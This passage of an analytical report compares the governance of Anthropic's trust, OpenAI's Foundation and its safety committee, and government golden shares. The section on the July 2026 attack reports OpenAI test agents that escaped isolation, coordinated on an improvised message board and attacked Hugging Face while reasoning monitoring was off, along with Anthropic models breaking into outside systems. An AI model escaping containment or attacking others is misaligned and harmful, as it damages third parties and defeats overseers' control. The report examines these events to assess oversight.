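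The trust agreement became public in October 2026, as an exhibit to the registration statement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, a different group from the investors Fortune described. Employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters, which on this reading include overriding the trust.

The Class F share changes the arithmetic even if one keeps the old percentages. Suppose an override needed 85% of the general vote as it stands after the listing. The founders' share supplies 50.1 points, so they would need another 34.9 from the Class A holders, who have 49.9 between them:

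34.9 / 49.9 = 69.9%

To reach the 85% threshold, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they own themselves. At a 75% threshold, they would need 24.9 more percentage points, or almost exactly half of the Class A votes. If the threshold counts all outstanding votes, small investors who never vote would help the trust. For example, if 80% of the Class A shares voted, the founders would need about 87% of those votes to reach 85%.

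Without the founders, all the other holders together have at most 49.9%, so they could not reach any threshold above half. This protects the trust from investors who want faster growth or a higher share price, including a hostile buyer who acquires every Class A share on the market. But the founders' share also leaves the trust more exposed to the founders themselves.

If the employees' approval decides the matter, the Class A votes may matter little. Four founders can direct the Class F share, so the employees would be the trust's main defence against the founders. They may be a better defence than they first appear, because many joined Anthropic for its mission and they know more about its models than any outside investor. But they work for the founders, and most presumably own stock that rises with the company's success. Rijo also reports that employees who go to a competitor lose their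 Class E shares, so an employee who left in protest and joined another AI developer would lose the vote too.

### When the special shares end

Once too few founders remain in Founder LLC, the Class F share lapses after a transition period, and the Class A holders would then have the whole general vote. The Standard reports that the board would also be split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and one group up for election each year. This is an old takeover defence, because a buyer who wins one election gains only about a third of the seats at stake.

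At that point the trust would be the most powerful holder in the company, because it would still elect the majority of the board and no other holder would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

The Class T share could also end or pass to someone else. Anthropic says in the registration statement that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to The Standard, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the share passed to a holder not bound by its mission. This safeguard is modest because a PBC's directors have much freedom in balancing its purpose against profit.

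Control of the board depends heavily on which of the two shares ends first. If the founders' share ends first, the trust keeps its majority and the public gains a real vote on the other three seats. If the Class T share ends first and its seats pass to the general vote, the founders could elect all seven directors. The founders therefore stand to gain the most power from ending the trust.

The founders also have a financial interest in the outcome. At the offer price of $83, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

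### What the trust has done with its power

The trust's publicly known actions are mainly board appointments. It has elected at least four directors since 2024, and no public dispute with the founders has tested whether it would remove one.

The trust has also reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of Mythos, a model the company at first made available only to selected organisations. This is the best-known account of the trust affecting a decision about a model. Giving advice is part of the trust's job, and its power to choose most of the board makes that advice hard to ignore. But Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful with Mythos, so the episode can't show what would happen if the trustees wanted caution and the founders did not.

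The vacancies are easier to interpret. The trust's main power is to fill seats, so leaving one empty for at least five months is a poor sign, particularly when the vacancy left it without a majority. There may be an innocent explanation, since good candidates for the board of an AI developer often have conflicts of interest, and a hurried choice could do more harm than a vacancy. But a trust that expected a confrontation would probably still have treated the seat as urgent.

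### Is the trust too weak?

Critics began to question the trust's power well before they could read its terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that stockholders could overrule the trustees. A commenter distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. The stockholder override belongs to the first category, but the empty seats are a failure in practice that better legal drafting would not fix.

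Some early suspicions about the trust now look weaker. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* raised a concern about a clause that lets the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce the trust. An independent person told its author that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but the author had not verified this. Publishing the trust agreement also answered part of the complaint about secrecy, though this happened three years after Anthropic began to present the trust as a safeguard.

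Another criticism, from Mowshowitz, is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The appointments partly support him. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior positions in large organisations, and none made his name in AI research. The trustee with the strongest background in alignment left in 2024. But experienced executives may be more willing than researchers to confront a chief executive, and they can hire people to explain the technical evidence. They would need to know when to ask for that help, though, and most of their information comes from the managers they might have to overrule.

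Anthropic argues for flexibility on the grounds that nobody had tried this structure before. The trust's designers could not know whether the trustees would be competent or would use their power as intended. A mistake that nobody could correct might damage the mission as badly as having no trust. The designers therefore chose rising thresholds, which would make changes easiest while the trust was new and had little power, and hardest once it controlled the board and the stakes were higher.

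This argument is serious because, without an override, four or five people who choose their own successors could indefinitely control a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and nobody outside could dismiss them for bad judgment. The paper that Fortune reported on called Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, but not for resolving the tension between mission and investors.

The argument supports having some override, but it does not show that the founders should be part of it, since they run the company that the trust exists to check. Their defence would be that they are more committed to the mission and know the technology better than any investor, and Anthropic's filing makes much the same claim when it explains the Class F share. That may well be true, but the trust is most valuable if the founders turn out to be wrong about something important, and their sincerity would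 not help then. If the override also required the consent of somebody outside the company, such as a court, bad trustees could still be removed, but the founders and their staff could not do it alone.

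## OpenAI: a charity's special shares and a safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops ChatGPT. Anthropic's trust can elect only four of Anthropic's seven directors, so on paper the Foundation has far more control. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board it oversees, whereas Anthropic's trustees are a separate group from its directors.

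### How the charity kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control by turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder that paid for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

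The Attorneys General of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed both not to object to its restructuring. They negotiated with the company for about a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that they obtained. The public-interest lawyers and former OpenAI employee behind the Not For Private Gain campaign opposed the original plan.

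OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The concessions appear in two documents, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Not For Private Gain's references to both documents show that they match on nearly every point, though only California's covers keeping the headquarters in that state.

The restructuring left the Foundation with 26% of the company's equity, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the other 47%. New share issues have probably diluted the Foundation's stake since then. In November 2026 the Russian trade publication Sostav reported that OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that might reach $20 billion. If the Foundation still had 26% before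 that sale and bought none of the new shares, the $11 billion reduced its stake to about 25.8%, and the full $20 billion would reduce it to 25.6%. Any share issues earlier in the year would have reduced it further, so its current stake is uncertain.

The Foundation's stake has still grown in value, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion in September. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, but the group noted that OpenAI had not said whether its own 5% would come from the Foundation's shares.

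The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation gets significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount increases with the price. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would be better for the public. The warrant alone is probably a weak incentive to rush, since the share price in 2040 depends little on whether a model comes out this month or next, and a serious accident could wreck it. But the Foundation's ordinary shares already tie most of its wealth to the company's success.

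### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, the Class N common stock, regardless of its percentage of the equity. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors without anyone else's approval.

The Foundation and the other stockholders share the power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's charter, says that removal requires a two-thirds vote and that stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

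Two thirds would be hard to reach against the Foundation's wishes. Suppose each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal. The other stockholders have 74% between them, so the share of their own votes they need is

66.7 / 74 = 90.1%

At the October 2025 percentages, the other shareholders could not reach the required vote without Microsoft. If dilution reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, they would need about 83% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold.

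Stockholders who removed a director still could not choose the replacement. The company's board appears to have nine directors, so stockholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation would fill their seats. Not For Private Gain argues that the power still weakens the Foundation, because investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. For now, the power is more useful for warning those directors than for taking over the board.

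Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation keeps its appointment and consent rights only as long as it holds the shares. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Giving up the shares is not explicitly listed, though it would presumably count as a change of control.

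The notice must include all the material facts, or it does not count as filed. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. But he cannot veto the proposal under the memorandum, and would have to go to court to stop it.

### Changes that need the Foundation's consent

The memorandum lists six steps that the company cannot take without the Foundation's prior written approval. In plain words, they are:

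- amending the company's corporate governance guidelines
- amending the article of the charter that states its mission
- agreeing to a merger or similar deal that hands the company to new owners, or selling material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating or issuing stock that votes in the election of directors, with exceptions for authorising more Class B common stock and for issuing it in acquisitions
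- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately, "including by way of merger or otherwise"

The drafters avoided two common mistakes with veto shares. The last item covers mergers, the route that defeated the preferred stockholders in *Warner*. The fourth stops the company from issuing more Class N shares to a friendlier holder who could outvote the Foundation within the class.

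The list also has gaps. A charter change that harmed every class equally would not trigger the last consent. Reincorporating in another state is not on the list, although it would need consent if it altered the Class N rights or the mission clause. The company can also keep issuing shares with no vote on directors, so the Foundation has no general protection against dilution.

None of the six consents covers a model release or a training run. The Foundation's power over those comes from a special rule about safety decisions and from a committee of its own board.

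### A rule against weighing profit

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, in place of a PBC's usual balancing duty. The memorandum says that they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

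Suppose releasing a model would earn $2 billion but carries a risk that the directors think two more months of work would reduce. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must consider only whether releasing the model now would serve humanity better than waiting.

A determined board could still bring money back into the decision by tying it to the mission. It could argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones. The Reuters trustees reasoned similarly when they approved the Thomson merger. The rule does at least exclude the simplest argument for a risky release, that investors expect one.

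The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. It covers everything members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do in that role, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase elsewhere. The group also regrets that the rule does not explicitly extend to matters such as lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict.

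It is also uncertain how a Delaware court would treat the rule. The memorandum relies on Section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board exercises its powers. But the PBC statute says that directors "shall" balance several interests, while this clause requires them to ignore one. The first ruling on the balancing duty, in the MPower case of July 2026, did not involve a clause like this.

### Where the safety committee sits, and whom it binds

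The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees safety and security practices for developing and deploying models at the Foundation and the companies it controls. The memorandum confirms that the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

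A charity's committee cannot directly give orders to a separate company's staff. The memorandum therefore requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's underlying authority comes from a nonprofit board resolution dated 15 September 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution.

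If the company released a model after the committee had refused, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract and could also replace the company's entire board. Replacing the board doesn't require a court, and it is a stronger remedy than the one in the model clause for a veto share, which gave the Trust only a majority of the directors after a breach.

The contract does not bind outsiders, so a refusal by the committee would not by itself stop Microsoft from using a model it had already received under its licence.

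Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer, though he is not a director. He also receives the information the board regularly gets and anything extra on AI safety and security. When OpenAI announced the independent committee in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. All three were still directors of both the Foundation and the company in 2026.

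Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026. If the other members have not changed, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

The memorandum protects the committee's powers better than its membership. The Foundation must tell California's Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and must promptly send him any material change to the contract. It must also keep the committee's chair off the company's board. Apart from that, the Foundation's board is free to choose the members, so it could weaken the committee without changing its powers, much as Magnum did to the board of Ben & Jerry's.

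### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

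This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute, because management went along with the requests. Kolter also did not specify in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

In August OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work as its next model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In early September OpenAI began releasing Astra, at first to selected customers. Later that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

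| Decision in 2026 | What is known about the committee's part | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Formal delays of models, described in May | Requested two, according to Kolter | The committee asked and the company complied |
| Pause in some Astra training and evaluation, August | Not established | OpenAI; the body within it is not established |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra, September | Had the final say on whether to release; its actual decision is not established | Not established |
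| Pause in training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | Not established | OpenAI; the body within it is not established |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not established | Not established |

The committee was probably most involved in the release of Astra. Sizov (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report for a Ukrainian news site, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. If so, it must have approved the release or chosen not to stop it. The committee may have demanded the limits on who got access, or management may have proposed them.

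OpenAI later described the September pause in an essay credited to the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the essay as saying that the company paused to do safety and security work, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The summary does not specify whether the committee required the pause, the board ordered it, or the executives chose it.

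Whether the committee could have ordered a pause in training is also debatable. Its mandate covers the development of models, and a pause is an obvious way to reduce a risk. But the memorandum says its powers go "up to and including" a halt to a release, which a lawyer for the company could read as the upper limit. The unpublished contract may settle the question.

OpenAI held back models in 2026 and accepted the cost, but it is unclear how much the Foundation influenced those decisions. Management could have made them alone after the events of July.

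### The attack that began before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them escaped onto the internet. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

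Not For Private Gain set out the warnings OpenAI had before the attack. Agents had been communicating on an improvised internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it, then resumed the tests three days later. The system that monitors the models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

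A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not asked to release anything. The committee could have acted only through its wider oversight of how the company develops and tests models, and only if it knew about the warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

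OpenAI's written policies were of limited help to the committee. As of September, the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the restructuring or the committee's power to halt a release. It also set out no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the safeguards were added, and Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising its protections. The group gives the company some credit for recognising the problem in August, when it announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

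On 16 November California sued the company and the Foundation over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test its models, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

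OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is fair, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But OpenAI's Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, had direct power over safety decisions, and the state has named it as a defendant.

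The memorandum gives California another way to learn about incidents like these. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and the company must supply timely information about its operations. Yet in November the office said it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

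### The same people on both boards

At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also joined the company's board. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid fragmented governance and to have the mission and commercial success "advance together."

The overlap has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early, while a separate charity board might learn of a risky model only when the company asked to release it. But these directors owe loyalty to the mission and the public as Foundation directors, and as company directors they must also consider stockholders' interests in everything except safety and security.

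The memorandum contains several terms meant to keep the two roles apart.

| Requirement | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | Met by Kolter |
| Within a year, at least one more director sits only on the Foundation's board | Christiano joined in September 2026, though the wording leaves room for argument |
| Independent directors form a majority of the company's board | Altman is the only manager on it, but critics dispute the independence of others |
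| Independent directors alone sit on the audit, pay and nomination committees | Robin Vince was due to chair the audit committee; full membership is not established |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training on their duties | Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation but presumes that OpenAI complies |

OpenAI came within seven weeks of the deadline for the second separate director. In July 2026 it added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial services company BNY, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that they would join both boards. Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he too would join both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

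The memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could mean that a director then on both boards had to leave the company's board, and OpenAI itself wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano was newly appointed, so nobody left the company's board. On a looser reading, his appointment is enough because he became a current director when he joined. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published for the restructuring's first anniversary, accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though "just barely".

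The overlap therefore fell from seven directors out of eight to nine out of eleven. If all eleven vote, removing a director of the company takes six votes. To use this remedy, the Foundation's most powerful, Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of the other nine, who are also company directors, to remove a colleague or themselves.

The two are more likely to prevail on the safety committee. If it still has five members and decides by majority, they need only one more vote to halt a release. This makes the committee the most independent part of the structure, and gives OpenAI's critics good reason to care who the other three members are.

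Christiano is unlikely to be a quiet member. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk that people catastrophically lose control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

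Critics also question how independent the remaining directors are. The company's own board decides who counts as independent. *Not For Private Gain* notes that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes, and to the start-up Sierra, an OpenAI partner run by Bret Taylor. Taylor chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, and became OpenAI's chair after the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. A director with a stake in a supplier has a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, which could conflict with the director's duty if the board has to vote on halting a release. These ties do not prove that anyone has put private interests first.

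### Two accounts of the first year

OpenAI says its restructuring keeps "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The Class N stock partly supports this claim because it carries the power to appoint the company's whole board, which no other body at a leading AI developer has. The claim is weaker regarding the people who exercise that power.

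In November 2025, Not For Private Gain considered the final terms of the deal a substantial improvement on the original plan, mainly because the Foundation had kept approval rights over safety. It still thought the restructuring went against the charitable mission. The Foundation no longer managed the whole business, as the old nonprofit had, and it lost the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it.

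The group also valued a requirement that the company adopt the *OpenAI Charter*, a concession that has had less attention. This statement of principles, which is separate from the company's legal charter, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

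By September 2026 the group was more worried. Of the 20 commitments it checked, it rated five as met and eight as presumably met. It rated three as potentially breached: the rule that only the mission counts on safety questions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the independent majority on the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

The complaint about resources is the most persuasive of the three. A few part-time directors must oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help. The Foundation had hired people for its grant-making, and in March it was looking for an executive director, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It still had no chief executive in September. At the Musk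 trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

The Foundation could solve this problem quickly. The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation staff and technology for free, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees would be checking their own employer, so the committee would do better to hire its own staff. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend in 2026.

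The first potential breach is much harder to judge from outside. Not For Private Gain infers from the Hugging Face attack that the company may not have put safety first. But directors who consider only the mission can still make a bad decision, or never hear about the problem. Minutes of the committee's meetings would help show which of these happened, so the group wants the Attorneys General to demand written records made at the time of each decision.

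### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing (AP, 2026). The filing was confidential (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), so it did not show investors or the public what would happen to the Class N stock. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) gave 2027 as a possible listing date.

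The existing terms would give the Foundation a strong position if the company sought to list its shares. The company would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights or, apart from the Class B exceptions, to create new stock that can vote for directors. California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to materially reduce the Class N rights. However, most of the people deciding whether the Foundation should consent would also be directors of the company.

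Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would both survive. The contract is more vulnerable because the company and the Foundation can amend it by agreement and only have to send the Attorney General a copy. A public registration statement would probably reveal the contract's terms, including what the committee can veto. It would also give the Foundation's current percentage.

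OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, because the Foundation alone elects its directors. The memorandum would require a majority of independent directors even if the exchange did not, but it lets the company's board decide which directors count as independent.

A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell ordinary shares to fund the $25 billion in grants it has promised. It could sell all of them and still appoint every director through the Class N stock. But it would then have no ordinary votes to cast against the removal of a director, so the other stockholders could remove one with two thirds of their votes, down from the 90% they needed at the restructuring.

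## Governments as holders of veto rights

A government can hold the same kinds of rights as OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust, and it can often get them without paying, because companies need its permission for other things. The US government, for example, obtained its veto at US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm.

A veto share differs from the other ways governments influence companies. It covers one company and lets an official decide each case as it comes up, whereas regulation sets rules for every company in a category. Foreign investment screening lets a government block a purchase or attach conditions to it, but normally only when the buyer is foreign. A passive equity stake gives the government a share of the profits, and perhaps some votes, but no power to stop a decision alone.

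The US government has already cut off access to AI models without owning any part of the developer. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export control directive, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Anthropic said on 30 June that officials had cleared it to restore access after it took steps to resolve their safety concerns. A veto share in an AI developer would therefore be useful only if it added to the powers the state already has. It could give the government earlier notice and a say over matters that export controls don't cover, such as a change in the company's purpose.

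### The US Steel golden share

Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel in December 2023. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviewed the deal under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. It found a threat to national security but could not agree on a remedy, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how the two companies then sued, while Japan's prime minister and some congressional Republicans lobbied President Trump. Trump ordered a new review in April.

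Trump's June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept the ban on the acquisition in place unless the companies signed a national security agreement and continued to comply with it. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel announced that the agreement provided for about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a golden share for the government. The acquisition closed on 18 June.

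The share is a single share of Class G preferred stock. According to the law firm Cravath, media reports describe it as having no economic value and say that the government cannot sell or transfer it. The veto has no end date. The agreement itself is confidential, but the charter is public and the companies have disclosed the main terms. Taken together, the lists in the *Harvard Law Review* comment and from S&P Global show that US Steel needs consent to:

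- reduce the promised investment
- change its name, or move its headquarters
- move its legal home outside the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- buy competing businesses in the United States
- take certain decisions on closing or idling its existing American plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The government can also appoint one director.

The charter is unusual in tying consent to a particular president. While Trump is president, US Steel needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At other times, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce Departments, according to S&P Global. The charter does not mention future presidents, but a White House official told CNBC that they could also hold the veto or designate someone else (Newsio, 2025).

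In November 2025, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. The companies had described this as a seat for an independent director. Shapiro is presumably independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a government employee and loses the seat if he leaves government employment, unless Trump directs otherwise.

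### The Granite City plant

The government used its new power within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. CBT News reported that the plan affected nearly 800 workers, whom the company would keep paying. It also reported that the union thought the plan broke a promise to keep the plant operating until 2027.

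Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told US Steel's chief executive that Trump was invoking the golden share, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Japan Times (2025). US Steel reversed its decision on 19 September. In its statement, the company said only that it had wanted flexibility and was pleased to have found a solution, and did not mention a veto.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment describes this as an exercise of the veto. The White House also said it had intervened to block the decision (WTTW News, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision*, 2025). But Transport Topics quotes more of the statement, which says the administration intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". It is probably more accurate to call this a successful threat, since US Steel withdrew the plan before anyone published a formal refusal.

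The White House apparently needed only a phone call to stop the owner, because it had so much other power over it, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent board had to ask a judge to stop its parent company. Trump's order approved the purchase only as long as the companies complied with the agreement, so a serious breach could have put the acquisition at risk. Some experts still consider the formal remedies weak. The comment cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who argued in a piece for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, that the government has few good ways to enforce the agreement.

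The government also had time to act, because US Steel announced its plan about two months before the work was due to stop. An AI developer, however, can release a model without warning. The definition of the veto might have mattered more in a longer dispute, because US Steel could have argued that it was not closing or idling the plant if it was still paying the workers.

### Intel and MP Materials

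The government owns much more than a single share of the chipmaker Intel but has fewer formal powers there. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake, using money that Congress had set aside for chip manufacturing. In its announcement, Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need stockholder approval, with limited exceptions.

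That promise strengthens the board. If stockholders vote every Intel share and a proposal needs more than half of them, a government vote of 9.9% against it means that supporters need more than 50 / 90.1, or about 55.5%, of the other shares. Intel also gave the government a five-year warrant for another 5% of the company, which the government can use only if Intel comes to own less than 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling control of that business by making a sale more expensive for the other stockholders, but it does not forbid a sale.

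The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, makes the department both an investor and a customer. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the department would buy $400 million of convertible preferred stock and receive a ten-year warrant for common shares. Together these would give it 15% of the company, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. A warrant carries no vote until its holder exercises it, and preferred stock votes only as its terms provide. Lawfare's account of the deal mentions neither a board seat nor a veto. But the department also guaranteed a minimum price for some of MP's products and agreed to buy its magnets. MP's dependence on the department for its prices gives the department influence regardless of its voting rights.

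| Company | Government's holding | Ordinary votes | Veto | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | One share with no economic value | None reported | Yes, over listed decisions | One |
| Intel | 9.9% of the stock, and a warrant | Yes, but mostly promised to the board | No | None |
| MP Materials | Preferred stock and a warrant, together worth 15% | Depends on the preferred stock's terms | None reported | None reported |

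### China's special management shares

In China, state-backed investors hold stakes of about 1%, known as special management shares, in subsidiaries of several internet companies. Government rules from 2017 provide for these shares at some online news services but leave the details to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The best-documented terms come from Weibo, a social media company that files reports with the US markets regulator. In 2020 a state-backed company paid about 10.7 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million, for 1% of a Weibo subsidiary. Weibo disclosed that the investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing. As at Ecosia, these powers come from special terms rather than the size of the stake.

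ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models, has a similar arrangement. Chinese company records show that a state-backed investor took 1% of its main domestic subsidiary in 2021, and an official with a background in internet regulation joined the subsidiary's three-person board. ByteDance has confirmed the stake and says it relates to licences for its Chinese services. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that the official had a say over strategy, mergers and senior appointments, including the person in charge of content. His exact powers are less certain because ByteDance has not published terms as detailed as Weibo's.

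Company records also show a 1% state-backed stake, dating from January 2023, in a media subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. News reports at the time described talks about a similar stake at Tencent, another AI developer.

These shares are in subsidiaries that run media services, and there is no public evidence that any of them includes a veto over training or releasing an AI model. China already regulates public AI services directly by requiring security assessments and algorithm registration. A director inside the company could still learn about a product before the regulator receives a formal application, and could raise objections while the product is still easy to change.

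### Proposals for public stakes in American AI developers

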